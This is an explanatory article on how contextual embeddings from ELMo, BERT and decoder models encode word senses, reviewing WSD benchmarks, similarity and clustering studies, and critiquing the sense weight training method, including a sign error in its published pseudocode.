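# Finding the dimensions that encode word sense in contextual embeddings, and how the answer depends on the layer

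## What are contextual embeddings, word senses and layers?

A contextual embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, that a language model computes for one occurrence of a word in its sentence. The word *bank* gets one vector in a sentence about checks and a different one in a sentence about canoes. Each number in the list is a dimension, and a typical model uses several hundred. Some research looks for the dimensions that encode a word's meaning. *Incremental Sense Weight Training for the Interpretation of Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Jiang, Yang and Choi, 2019) groups vectors whose words share a dictionary sense and scores each dimension by how much it helps hold the group together. Between its input and its output, a model has a series of processing stages called layers, and the paper's results changed from one layer to the next.

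### From one vector per word to one per occurrence

Older methods such as word2vec and GloVe learn a single fixed vector for each word and place words that appear in similar contexts near each other. The vector for *bank* therefore mixes its financial and river meanings in proportion to how often each appears in the training text. Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2018) call this the meaning conflation deficiency in *From Word to Sense Embeddings*. It also distorts the vectors of other words. In their example, the unrelated words *rat* and *screen* end up closer together because each resembles a different meaning of *mouse*. *Bank* could pull *loan* and *shore* together in the same way.

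*Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, a model that instead computes a word's vector from the whole sentence. The paper compares ELMo with GloVe on the word *play*. The nearest neighbours of GloVe's single vector were mostly sports words and other forms of the verb, such as *game*, *played* and *football*. ELMo matched a sentence about a baseball play with another about sport, and a sentence about a Broadway play with another about the stage. Two examples are weak evidence, but Peters and colleagues also ran a test on standard data, described below.

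### What ELMo, BERT and decoders compute

ELMo produces three vectors for every word. Layer 0 depends only on spelling, so *bank* has the same layer 0 vector in every sentence. The network applies 2,048 filters to short character sequences and compresses the result to 512 numbers. Layers 1 and 2 are bidirectional LSTMs. An LSTM is a network that processes a sentence one word at a time and updates a running state. ELMo runs one LSTM left to right, trained to predict the next word, and another right to left, trained to predict the previous word. At each layer, it joins the 512 numbers from each direction into a vector of 1,024.

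That last step matters to anyone interested in single dimensions. Take "The bank approved the loan" and "The bank eroded after the flood". The left-to-right half of the vector for *bank* depends only on "The bank", so it is identical in the two sentences, and whatever tells the two meanings apart has to sit in the other half. (Applications often use a weighted sum of ELMo's three layers. Studies that compare layers keep them separate.)

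*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used transformer layers, which process all the words of a text at once. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and 768 dimensions, and the larger one has 24 layers and 1,024 dimensions. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) describes how each layer contains several "attention heads", each of which computes a weighted mixture of information from the words in the text. A small network then processes their output. Skip connections add each layer's incoming vector back in, so the vector changes incrementally from layer to layer.

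BERT's vector for *bank* depends on the words on both sides in every layer, including the first. To make this possible, Devlin and colleagues selected 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with a blank marker, and trained the model to recover the originals from the surrounding text. Without the blanks, a model that uses both sides could copy the answer.

Layer 0 of BERT differs slightly from ELMo's. BERT splits text into pieces from a vocabulary of about 30,000, and the input vector for each piece is the sum of vectors for the piece itself, its position and its text segment. Two occurrences of *bank* therefore start from the same vector only "up to positional variation" (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026, *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*). Any separation by meaning in later layers must come from the surrounding text. Rarer words may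 span several pieces, and researchers commonly average their vectors to get one vector per word.

GPT and most later text generators are decoders, which work from left to right. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a word in an encoder such as BERT can draw on the words to its right, which is "strictly forbidden" in a decoder. A decoder's vector for a word therefore depends only on that word and the words before it, at every layer. In the two sentences above, a decoder computes the same vector for *bank*, so no method of analysis could recover the sense from it. The vectors for later words, *loan* or *flood*, can reflect the difference.

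*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) describes working around this by giving GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and two other decoders each paragraph twice in a row and analysing only the second copy, where every word has the complete first copy before it. Comparisons between BERT and a decoder need a precaution like this, because a low score for the decoder may only mean that the clue to a word's sense came after the word.

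### The senses of *bank*

Grouping vectors by meaning requires first deciding how many meanings a word has. Most studies take their list of senses from WordNet, a lexical database for computers. Its basic unit is the synset, a set of synonyms that stands for one sense, usually with a short definition (Miller, 1995, *WordNet*). Links connect each synset to others, such as a more general one. Version 3.0 has 155,287 distinct words and phrases in 117,659 synsets, according to WordNet's *wnstats* page.

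Open English Wordnet, a free database organized the same way, lists ten senses of *bank* as a noun and eight as a verb. The first noun sense is sloping land beside water, and the second is the financial institution. Others include a row of switches, the funds of a gambling house and the tilt of an aircraft in a turn. Some senses are close in meaning. The institution that "holds the mortgage on my home" and the building "on the corner of Nassau and Witherspoon" count as separate senses, though many sentences about banks would fit either. It is arguably not an error if a model's vectors fail to separate these two.

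Only about 17% of WordNet's entries have more than one sense, but they are the words people use most. In *Using a Semantic Concordance for Sense Identification*, Miller, Chodorow and colleagues found that 73% of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in 103 passages of American prose were ambiguous.

Those passages belonged to an early version of SemCor, the corpus used in most work on sense groups. Annotators marked each such word in the texts with its WordNet sense. SemCor now has 352 documents and about 226,000 sense tags. The tags cover 33,362 senses, so each sense has fewer than seven examples on average. Many sense groups are therefore tiny, and any claim about the dimensions of a rare sense of *bank* would be based on a handful of sentences.

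### Test sets and the baseline to beat

Word sense disambiguation (WSD) is the task of choosing the right dictionary sense for a word in its sentence. *Word Sense Disambiguation* (Raganato, Camacho-Collados and Navigli, 2017) converted five existing test sets to one format and one version of WordNet, and later studies mostly use this collection. The table gives the size of each set, the average number of candidate senses per test word, and the score of a very simple method trained on SemCor.

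| Test set | Test words | Candidate senses | Most-frequent-sense F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senseval-2 | 2,282 | 5.4 | 65.6 |
| Senseval-3 | 1,850 | 6.8 | 66.0 |
| SemEval-07 | 455 | 8.5 | 54.5 |
| SemEval-13 (nouns only) | 1,644 | 4.9 | 63.8 |
| SemEval-15 | 1,022 | 5.5 | 67.1 |
| All five | 7,253 | 5.8 | 64.8 |

F1 combines the share of a system's answers that are correct with the share of all test words it gets correct. If a system answers for every test word, F1 equals accuracy.

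The simple method is the most-frequent-sense baseline, which assigns each word the sense it has most often in SemCor, whatever the sentence. A similar baseline always picks the first sense in WordNet and scores 65.2 over the five sets. With the list for *bank* above, it would label every noun *bank* as a riverside, even when the word means a financial institution.

A method that ignores the sentence already scores 65, which leaves a narrow range in which to see any effect of context. The best SemCor-trained system that Raganato and colleagues tested reached 69.6, and the trained systems chose the most frequent sense more than 70% of the time. A WSD score of 67 is therefore much weaker evidence about a model's vectors than it seems, and a difference of one or two points between two sets of dimensions needs careful interpretation.

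### Cosine similarity and centroids

Researchers usually compare two vectors by the angle between them. The cosine similarity of vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u · v multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the products, and |u| is the length of u. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Length makes no difference: (4, 1) and (8, 2) have a similarity of 1.

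Here are four occurrences of *bank*, with invented vectors of two dimensions in place of BERT's 768.

| Occurrence | Sense | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| He cashed a check at the bank | financial | (4, 1) |
| That bank holds the mortgage | financial | (3, 2) |
| They pulled the canoe up on the bank | riverside | (1, 4) |
| He sat on the bank of the river | riverside | (1, 2) |

The two financial vectors have a similarity of 14 / (√17 × √13) = 0.94, while the check and canoe vectors have a similarity of 8 / 17 = 0.47. A sense group's within-group similarity is the average similarity over all pairs of vectors in the group. Sense weight training uses this average.

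The centroid of a group is the average of its vectors. Here the centroids are (3.5, 1.5) for the financial sense and (1, 3) for the riverside sense. In a new sentence, "The boat drifted towards the bank", the model computes the vector (2, 3) for *bank*. Its similarity is 0.84 to the financial centroid and 0.96 to the riverside centroid, so nearest-centroid classification assigns it the riverside sense. This method involves no training beyond taking averages, so the classifier can add little information that the vectors lack, which makes it popular for studying embeddings.

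Peters and colleagues did this with ELMo. They averaged its vectors for each sense in SemCor and gave each test word the sense with the nearest average. The method scored 67.4 with layer 1 and 69.0 with layer 2 on a suite of test sets. Always choosing WordNet's first sense scored 65.9. For words that never occur in SemCor, they used WordNet's first sense, so part of each score comes from WordNet rather than from ELMo's vectors.

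### Probes, masks and anisotropy

A probe is a measurement or small classifier that researchers use to test what information a model's vectors contain. The nearest-centroid method is one of the simplest probes.

A mask, in the sense used from here on, is a list of dimensions that a researcher sets to zero before a test. (BERT's "masked" training hides words, which is a different thing.)

Anisotropy is the tendency of a model's vectors to point in similar directions, so that even unrelated words have high similarity. Suppose the toy vectors had a third dimension with the value 10 in every occurrence. The similarity between the check and the canoe would rise from 0.47 to 0.92, although the new dimension has no bearing on meaning. Masking it would bring the similarity back to 0.47. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, warns that a similarity of 0.95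 between occurrences of a word is low if two random words average 0.99 in the same layer. The paper corrects for this by measuring the average for random words in each layer and subtracting it.

### Present, located, used

If a nearest-centroid probe on layer 10 of BERT picks the right sense of *bank* far more often than the baseline does, then that layer's vectors contain information about the sense. This result doesn't show which dimensions of the vectors hold that information.

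Information about a word's sense might lie in a few individual dimensions or along a direction, meaning a weighted combination of dimensions. In the toy example, the first number minus the second is positive for both financial vectors and negative for both riverside ones. In a real model, such a combination could include hundreds of dimensions, none of which stands out on its own. The layer matters too, since the same information may be easy to find in one layer and hard to find in another.

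BERT's vectors may carry a distinction that has no effect on the words it predicts. Rogers and colleagues quote a caution from earlier work on probes that observing a pattern "does not tell us how it is used". Masking vectors copied from the model cannot show whether the model uses the distinction, because the masking happens after the model has finished its computation and cannot change its output.

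To test whether a model uses a kind of information, a researcher has to change something inside the model while it runs. Rogers and colleagues describe one approach that removes the information and measures how much the model's predictions worsen. It showed that BERT relies on parts of speech to predict words. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) manipulates single attention heads to measure their effect on how a model disambiguates words. For *bank*, one could give a decoder the text "She paid the check in at the bank and asked the", alter the vector for *bank* partway through the layers, and see whether *teller* becomes a less likely next word.

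## Do occurrences of a word in the same sense lie close together?

Searching for the dimensions that a sense group shares assumes that the group's vectors lie close together. If BERT's vectors for the riverside *bank* were scattered among those for the financial *bank*, any dimensions the riverside ones shared would only reflect which sentences happen to be in SemCor. Some researchers have tested this assumption by training a classifier on labelled occurrences and having it classify new ones. Others have clustered the vectors without labels and checked whether the clusters match dictionary senses. Classifiers do fairly well on BERT's vectors, but clustering does much worse.

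### Sorting new occurrences with labelled examples

Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, repeated on the 12-layer BERT the nearest-centroid test that Peters and colleagues had run on ELMo, again with averages from SemCor. The method scored an F1 of 71.1, against 64.8 for always choosing the most frequent sense. The score rose through BERT's layers without a dip, so the last layer did best. (A learned projection of the vectors raised it slightly, to 71.5.)

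Coenen and colleagues list ELMo at 70.1, only one point behind BERT. This looks like a copying error, because in the table Peters and colleagues published, 70.1 is the score of an older supervised system and ELMo's better layer scores 69.0. BERT's lead over ELMo is therefore about two points, still a small gap.

*Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation* (Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that people would score about 80% with WordNet's senses, because many of the distinctions are so fine. For example, two of the eight senses of the noun *star* differ only in whether the star is visible from Earth at night. BERT's centroids, at 71.1, are about 40% of the way from the baseline to the estimated human score. Loureiro and colleagues found that language models come close to solving the task for nouns when the senses are coarser and there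 is plenty of training data. They also found that averages over just three sentences per sense work nearly as well as averages over many more, which is reassuring because SemCor has few examples of most senses.

Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues (2019), in *Does BERT Make Any Sense?*, gave each test word the sense of the most similar labelled occurrence, without averaging. This is a less demanding test, because a sense could be spread over five separate places and still score well, as long as each occurrence had another occurrence of the same sense nearby. They compared the larger BERT with ELMo and Flair, a model that reads text character by character. The Senseval tests below cover a selection of words with their own training sentences, and differ from the all-words tests of the same name described earlier. For the SemEval tests, the table shows the results with SemCor as training data.

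| Test | Flair | ELMo | BERT | Most frequent sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senseval-2, selected words | 65.3 | 67.6 | 76.1 | 54.8 |
| Senseval-3, selected words | 68.8 | 70.7 | 78.6 | 59.0 |
| SemEval-07, coarse senses | 69.2 | 70.8 | 73.6 | 70.9 |
| SemEval-07, fine senses | 45.9 | 52.6 | 59.8 | 48.4 |

BERT beat the baseline by about 20 points on the Senseval tests, which have 11 and 33 training examples per sense. On SemCor, which has seven per sense, its lead was 3 points for coarse senses and 11 for fine ones. Wiedemann and colleagues attribute the smaller lead to sparse data, because when there are few examples to choose from, the nearest one may be near for reasons other than sense. For example, BERT wrongly matched a sentence about a marine sheltering behind a "grass bank" to one about guns along a "river bank". Both sentences have a military setting, but WordNet classes the first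 bank as a ridge and the second as a slope.

Both papers also include plots that flatten the vectors to two dimensions. Coenen and colleagues plotted *die* in 1,000 Wikipedia sentences and saw three distinct clusters, one of which varied gradually with the number of people who died. Wiedemann and colleagues plotted six senses of *bank*, and only BERT's vectors formed clear clusters, and only for some senses. These plots are weak evidence because, as Marques and colleagues point out, flattening loses most of the original space, so groups that look well separated in a plot may not be separated in the full vectors, and vice versa.

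### Comparing seven models by cosine similarity

Wang and Zhang (2022), in *Lost in Context?*, measured how similar a word's vectors are when its sense stays the same. They used a corpus with about 274,000 sense-labelled words and took vectors from the last layer of seven models. These included RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which are variants of BERT; SenseBERT, a variant also trained to predict WordNet's broad categories of meaning; XLNet, which learns to predict words in shuffled order; and GPT-2, a decoder. For comparison, they computed the average similarity among 10,000 random words.

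| Model | Same word, same sense | Different words, same sense | Random words | Gap between same word and random | Gap as share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 34% |
| BERT | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 38% |
| SenseBERT | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 51% |
| RoBERTa | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 55% |
| DeBERTa | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 45% |
| XLNet | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 13% |
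| GPT-2 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 67% |

GPT-2's 0.99 looks far better than BERT's 0.67, until one sees that two random words in GPT-2 already score 0.97. This is anisotropy, and a simple model shows what it does to the numbers. Suppose every vector is the sum of a part common to all words and an individual part at right angles to it, and that the individual parts all have the same length. If the common part accounts for a share s of the squared length, then

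cosine = s + (1 − s) × (cosine between the individual parts)

With s = 0.47, the cosine can range from −0.06 to 1, but with s = 0.97 it can only range from 0.94 to 1, whatever the two words mean. Raw cosines from different models are therefore not directly comparable.

Subtracting the random average helps, but the models are still not comparable, because the gap can be at most 1 minus the random average, which is 0.53 for BERT and 0.03 for GPT-2. The last column of the table gives each gap as a share of that maximum, and GPT-2 moves from near the bottom to the top. This does not show that GPT-2 is the best model, since rounding alone means its share could be anywhere from 40% to 86%.

 

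A larger problem with the comparison is that random pairs consist almost entirely of different words, so the gap mixes the effect of sharing a sense with the effect of being the same word. ELMo's layer 0 ignores context, so every occurrence of *bank* there has a similarity of 1 to every other. The gap would therefore be large even in a layer with no information about sense. Wang and Zhang do not report the similarity between occurrences of the same word in different senses, which would help separate the two effects. They do report results for different words with the same sense, which provide part of the missing evidence. BERT's synonyms score 0.62, against 0.47 for random words, though synonyms also tend to share a topic and a part of speech.

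Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan (2020), in *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge*, asked students to arrange the senses of each of 32 words on a screen, with related senses close together. They compared these layouts with the distances between the centroids of each sense's BERT embeddings and found a rank correlation of 0.565. Unrelated senses, such as the animal *bat* and the sports *bat*, were also further apart in BERT than related ones, such as *chicken* the animal and *chicken* the meat. So the distances between a word's senses in BERT reflect meaning to some degree.

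Wang and Zhang also trained probes to decide whether two occurrences share a sense, using 20,000 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs. A linear classifier scored between 60% and 65% on all seven models. A small neural network (an MLP) reached 86% on BERT and ELMo, 88% on SenseBERT and 81% on RoBERTa, but only 60% on XLNet and GPT-2.

The linear scores reveal little about the vectors, because a linear classifier cannot do this task. It receives the two vectors side by side and adds a score for one to a score for the other. For two senses A and B, the scores of the matching pairs AA and BB therefore have the same total as those of the mismatched pairs AB and BA, so no threshold can put both matching pairs above it and both mismatched pairs below. The neural network has no such limit, so its 86% is evidence that BERT's vectors contain sense information. Its failure on GPT-2 is harder to interpret.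 It scored slightly below the linear classifier there, although a network of this kind can reproduce a linear classifier's results, which suggests that the training went badly. GPT-2 also has no access to the words to the right of the one it is encoding.

A model can still distinguish a word's senses when their representations are highly similar in a late layer. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, found that the representations of a word's two senses grow more alike in the late layers of three decoders, the same layers where the models' predictions for the two senses differ most.

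### Similarity that has nothing to do with sense

The most consistent senses that Wang and Zhang found in BERT belonged to *microscopically* (0.996), *petitioner* (0.991) and *second* (0.985). The least consistent belonged to *pictorial*, *bear* and *neurotic*, all below 0.39. The top three words have only one or two senses each, but they also all come first in their example sentences.

This is a general bias. Among pairs at the same position in their sentences, the gap over random words was 0.42 for first words and about 0.2 at other positions. When Wang and Zhang put "She said:" in front of each sentence, the gap for the original first words fell to 0.31. ELMo's design explains part of the effect, because the left-to-right half of a word's vector is identical whenever that word opens two sentences.

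The bias leads to errors. Wang and Zhang used BERT's last layer to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, answering yes whenever the cosine similarity of its two embeddings exceeded a threshold. Accuracy was 53.5%, barely better than guessing, when the word came first in both sentences, and 67.9% for all other pairs. Putting quotation marks around the sentences raised accuracy for the first group to 61.9%.

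Same-sense similarity was highest for nouns and in short sentences, and its gap over the similarity of random words fell sharply for words with six or more senses. Similarity between occurrences of the same word in the same sense was high in the bottom layers, lower in the middle and higher again towards the top. These layer results are raw cosines, shown without a random average for each layer, so growing anisotropy alone could produce the rise towards the top.

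Neighbouring text can pull a vector towards the wrong sense. Coenen and colleagues took 25,096 pairs of SemCor sentences that use a word in different senses, such as "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach", and joined each pair with "and". In the separate sentences, 2.43% of the final-layer vectors were closer to the other sense's centroid than to their own. In the joined sentences, 8.23% were. Joining a random sentence instead had no such effect. (The 2.43% is not comparable to the F1 of 71.1. It comes from a choice between two senses, and each centroid was an average over all occurrences of the sense, apparently including the one under test.)

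### Looking for senses without labels

Yenicelik, Schmidt and Kilcher (2020), in *How does BERT capture semantics?*, ran both kinds of test on BERT's last layer. They first trained a linear classifier to separate the two most common senses of *was*, *one* and *is*. With 768 dimensions, success on the training data would not show that the vectors encode sense, because a flat boundary can almost always split 700 points into any two groups. So they reduced the vectors to fewer dimensions and tested the classifier on held-out examples. Accuracy was 74% with 10 dimensions, 80% with 20 and 89% with 100.

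They then ran five clustering algorithms on the vectors without labels. They scored the results with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is 1 when the clusters match the dictionary senses perfectly and around 0 when they match no better than chance. With default settings, none of the algorithms found distinct clusters. After 300 rounds of tuning, the best one reached 0.457 and the others between 0.170 and 0.316. These are the highest scores found during tuning, so they overstate how well the algorithms perform. Yenicelik and colleagues would require at least 0.7 to call the overlap significant. For *arms*, the best algorithm put weapons in one cluster but split the body part into three, which differed in mood (frightened, loving and confident). The researchers conclude that word senses in BERT occupy regions that blend gradually into one another.

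Some words cluster by sense much better than others. Yavas (2024), in *Assessing the Significance of Encoded Information in Contextualized Representations*, made the task easier by giving the algorithm the number of senses. The average ARI was 0.68 for unrelated senses and 0.36 for related ones. *Foot* scored a perfect 1.0, with the body part in one cluster and the unit of length in the other. *Ask* scored only 0.16, although "ask for something" and "ask a question" usually appear in different sentence structures.

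To find out what the clusters had in common, Yavas trained classifiers to predict them from simple features of the sentence. These features predicted the clusters better (F1 of 0.82) than they predicted the actual senses (0.76). The most useful features included punctuation, function words, the tense of the verb and the position of the word. For *ask*, they included whether the verb was in its base form and whether it was the sixth word. This part of the study covered only ten groups of senses, but its results are consistent with the sentence-position bias that Wang and Zhang found in a much larger sample.

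Word sense induction is the task of grouping a word's occurrences by sense without a dictionary. *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch, 2025) argues that the usual tests contain too many ambiguous words. It introduces a new test, built from SemCor, that keeps the natural mix of ambiguous words and words with a single sense.

Their measure, B-cubed F1, combines average precision and average recall. For each occurrence, precision is the share of its cluster that has the same sense, and recall is the share of all occurrences with that sense that are in its cluster. Suppose *bank* occurs ten times, eight times as an institution and twice as a riverside. Putting all ten in one cluster gives a precision of 0.68, a recall of 1 and a score of 0.81. Separating the two senses but also splitting the institutions into two clusters of four gives a precision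 of 1, a recall of 0.6 and a score of 0.75. An algorithm that splits occurrences by real differences unrelated to sense can therefore score lower than one that leaves them all in one cluster.

| Method | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster per word | 73.6 | 74.4 |
| BERT vectors, clustered | 71.1 | – |
| BERT vectors, with up to 150 extra sentences per word | 73.6 | 74.0 |
| PolyLM, a model that learns several vectors per word | 73.0 | 72.7 |
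| GPT-4o, prompted to sort the sentences | 66.9 | – |
| BERT with help from Wiktionary | 75.7 | 76.0 |
| One cluster per occurrence | 24.1 | – |

Only methods that used Wiktionary, for example to set the number of clusters, beat the baseline of putting all occurrences of a word in one cluster. Plain clustering of BERT's vectors matched that baseline only on verbs, which have the most senses (65.8 against 65.7). GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score doesn't show what current models could do if prompted, but the results for BERT's vectors don't become outdated in the same way.

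### Separable senses that form no cluster

A classifier can tell senses apart where a clustering algorithm cannot, as four invented vectors for *ask* illustrate. Their first dimension differs by sense and their second by the form of the verb.

| Occurrence | Vector |
|---|---|
| request, past tense | (1, 5) |
| request, base form | (1, −5) |
| question, past tense | (−1, 5) |
| question, base form | (−1, −5) |

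The centroids are (1, 0) for requests and (−1, 0) for questions, and nearest-centroid classification gets all four occurrences right. The labels determine which occurrences are averaged together, and averaging within each sense cancels out the difference in tense. A clustering algorithm has only the distances, so if it looks for two groups, it will split the occurrences by tense, because that difference is five times as large as the difference in sense. The similarity between the two requests is −0.92, while the similarity between a request and a question in the same tense is 0.92.

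Good classification therefore shows that the vectors differ consistently by sense. The difference may still be small, occurrences of one sense may not lie close together, and there may be no gap between one sense and the next. Clustering can also miss differences in sense, since the ARI can be near zero even when the senses are perfectly separable, as in this example.

Scores that directly measure the gaps between labelled groups can also be misleading. The silhouette coefficient compares each vector's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group. Marques and colleagues recommend computing it for only two groups at a time. With more groups, if the bank as institution and the bank as building lie close together, both senses score badly, even if both are far from the riverside sense.

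A search for sense dimensions starts from groups that BERT's vectors form on their own for *foot*, but from sentences that a lexicographer grouped for *ask*. The dimensions shared by the *ask* sentences in a group could as easily reflect the verb's tense or position in the sentence as its sense.

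## How does sense weight training pick out dimensions, and what did it find?

Before turning to sense weight training, Jiang (2019), in the Emory University undergraduate honours thesis *Incremental sense weight training for contextualized word embedding interpretation*, used principal component analysis (PCA) to look for what the vectors in a sense group have in common. PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors differs most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ next most, and so on.

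### The PCA method and why Jiang dropped it

The idea came from work on the older kind of embedding, with one vector per word. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found that all the vectors in word2vec or GloVe share a common part, whose length is between a sixth and a half of the average vector length. After they subtracted it, much of what remained lay along about ten of the 300 directions, and the top two largely tracked word frequency. Removing the common part and the top two or three directions made the similarities between vectors agree better with human judgements in 13 of 14 comparisons, and the average gain was 1.7 points.

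Jiang applied PCA to each sense group separately and kept the parts that Mu and Viswanath threw away. If μ is the group's centroid and u₁, u₂, … are its top directions, each vector v in the group becomes

v′ = μ + the sum, for i from 1 to d, of (uᵢ · (v − μ)) uᵢ

where d is a number chosen in advance. The new vector consists of the centroid plus the part of v's deviation that lies along the top d directions.

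This is an odd way to extract what a group shares, because the shared part is the centroid and the top directions are those in which the group's members differ most. In the invented vectors for *ask*, the two requests were (1, 5) in the past tense and (1, −5) in the base form. The top direction for that group is the tense of the verb, so the method would preserve the difference in tense and discard smaller differences.

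To test the method, Jiang averaged the new vectors in each group, computed the cosine similarity between the averages for every pair of senses, and compared the results with WordNet's path similarity. Path similarity is higher when fewer "is a kind of" links separate two senses. Jiang measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both methods put the pairs in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

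The correlation rose in 6 of 14 settings, all of them in the two smaller versions of ELMo. The largest gain was from 0.597 to 0.733, in layer 1 of the 512-dimension version. It fell for both BERT models (0.591 to 0.565 and 0.476 to 0.407) and in every layer of the largest ELMo. Because PCA brought no general improvement, Jiang dropped it and had a program try different combinations of dimensions instead.

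But the formula can't have produced these numbers. Deviations from an average add up to zero, and so do their projections onto any direction. The average of the new vectors is therefore still the original centroid μ, and all 14 correlations should have stayed the same. The program must have done something other than what the thesis describes, so the results provide little evidence for or against the method.

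### One weight for every dimension of every sense

Sense weight training (SWT) works on single dimensions. Each sense gets its own list of weights, one per dimension, so with a 512-dimension ELMo there are 512 weights for the riverside *bank* and another 512 for the financial one. A high weight is supposed to mean that the dimension matters for that sense. For each sense group in SemCor, the program goes through these steps:

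1. Compute the within-group similarity of the complete vectors.
2. Choose N dimensions and set them to zero in every vector of the group.
3. Compute the within-group similarity again.
4. Adjust the weights of those N dimensions according to how the similarity changed.
5. Go back to step 2 with a new choice of dimensions.

Jiang's thesis reports results after 1,000 rounds. The procedure never changes the language model, and it needs nothing from the model except the vectors.

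The two financial vectors for *bank* from earlier, (4, 1) and (3, 2), can show what the program can learn if we add a third dimension that tracks the word's position in the sentence. *Bank* is the last word in "He cashed a check at the bank", so its vector becomes (4, 1, 3). It is near the start of "That bank holds the mortgage", so its vector there becomes (3, 2, −3). Their similarity is now only 0.21. The table shows what happens if the program masks one dimension at a time.

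| Masked dimension | Similarity after masking | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.61 | −0.82 |
| 2 | 0.14 | −0.07 |
| 3 (position) | 0.94 | +0.73 |

Removing the position dimension makes the group much tighter, so its weight should fall. Removing dimension 1 pulls the group apart, so its weight should rise.

In practice, the program masks N dimensions at once and gives all N the same credit or blame, so a single round is weak evidence about any one of them. But if a program masked 50 of 512 dimensions at random, each dimension would be masked about 100 times in 1,000 rounds, each time with a different set of other dimensions, whose effects would tend to average out.

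SWT rewards dimensions that bring uses of the same sense close together, but it has no term for keeping different senses apart. Training the weights for the financial sense of *bank* therefore doesn't use the riverside sense.

Jiang did compare the two kinds of similarity before training. In the 768-dimension BERT model, the average similarity was 0.50 within a sense group but 0.68 between the centroids of different senses. Jiang suggested that BERT may learn the relations between senses better than the differences between them. But averaging is a more likely explanation, because it cancels much of what is peculiar to each sentence and so makes centroids more alike than single vectors. If each vector is the sum of a part shared by its sense and an individual part at right angles to everything else, the expected similarity between single vectors of two different senses is about 0.68 × 0.50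 = 0.34. BERT's vectors would then be more alike within a sense, at 0.50, than across senses.

### The printed formula has the wrong sign

Jiang and colleagues describe the weight update in words as the current similarity minus the previous one, times the mask minus one. The mask is 0 for dimensions set to zero and 1 for the rest, so "mask minus one" is −1 for the zeroed dimensions and 0 for the others. In the example, masking the position dimension gives (0.94 − 0.21) × (−1) = −0.73. The position dimension's weight falls, as it should, and the other two weights don't change.

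The pseudocode in the same paper has the two similarities the other way round:

grad = (S_pre − S_cur) × (mask − 1) − λ × sign(w)

S_pre is the previous similarity, S_cur is the current one, w is the weight, and the term with λ is a penalty explained below. The program adds a multiple of grad to the weight. With the numbers from the example, the first term is (0.21 − 0.94) × (−1) = +0.73, so the position dimension would gain weight for making the group less similar, and dimension 1 would lose weight for making it more similar. *Incremental Sense Weight Training for In-Depth Interpretation of Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Jiang, Yang and Choi, 2020), a two-page summary of the work, repeats the line with the same sign.

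The program that produced the results almost certainly followed the description in words rather than the sign as printed. After training, Jiang and colleagues masked the low-weight dimensions, and the within-group similarity rose in all 15 combinations of model and layer they measured. If the program had used the printed sign, the low-weight dimensions would be the ones that make a group's members similar, and masking them should have lowered the similarity.

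The earlier pseudocode in Jiang's thesis has a different problem. It multiplies by (w − 1) instead of (mask − 1). If w means the weights, as it does in the rest of the pseudocode, the update depends on how the similarity changed but not on which dimensions the program masked, so training could not distinguish one dimension from another. This too looks like a misprint.

The pseudocode computes the "previous" similarity once, from the complete vectors, and never updates it, although the name suggests the score from the round before. This is arguably the better design, because comparing each round with the complete vectors isolates the effect of removing the chosen dimensions. Comparing each round with the one before would mix the effect of the new mask with that of the old one.

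However, it only works if the program restores the vectors after each round, and the pseudocode omits this step. A program that followed the pseudocode literally would keep adding zeros until every vector was all zeros and its cosine was undefined. Reproducing SWT requires fixing the sign and adding this step.

### Choosing masks and updating weights

For the first n rounds, the program picks its N dimensions at random, so that every dimension gets tested. After that, it follows what Jiang and colleagues call an exploration-exploitation policy: with probability α it picks at random, and otherwise it favours dimensions with low weights. The later rounds therefore concentrate on dimensions that already look dispensable and remove many of them together. A dimension that got a high weight early on, perhaps by luck, has fewer chances to lose it.

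The λ term in the formula is an l1 penalty, meant to leave large weights only where there is evidence for them. In every round, it moves each weight towards zero by a fixed amount before scaling, including the weights of dimensions that the program did not mask in that round. If removing a dimension makes no difference, nothing offsets the penalty, so the dimension's weight drifts to zero.

The last ingredient is AdaGrad, a standard rule that gives every weight its own step size. It keeps a running total G of the squared values of grad for that weight and uses it to scale each step:

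G ← G + grad²

w ← w + γ × grad / (ε + √G)

The learning rate γ sets the overall size of the steps, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

AdaGrad affects what the final weights mean, which Jiang and colleagues don't discuss. If masking a dimension always changes the similarity by the same amount g, and we ignore the penalty, then G is k × g² after k rounds. The next step therefore has a size of about γ/√k, which doesn't depend on g. In the *bank* example, removing dimension 1 lowers the similarity by 0.82 and removing dimension 2 lowers it by 0.07, yet both would end up with nearly the same weight. In real training, the other dimensions in each mask add noise, so a dimension with a large effect will push its weight in the same direction more reliably than one with a small effect. Even so, the weights reflect how consistently a dimension helps its group at least as much as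 how strongly it does.

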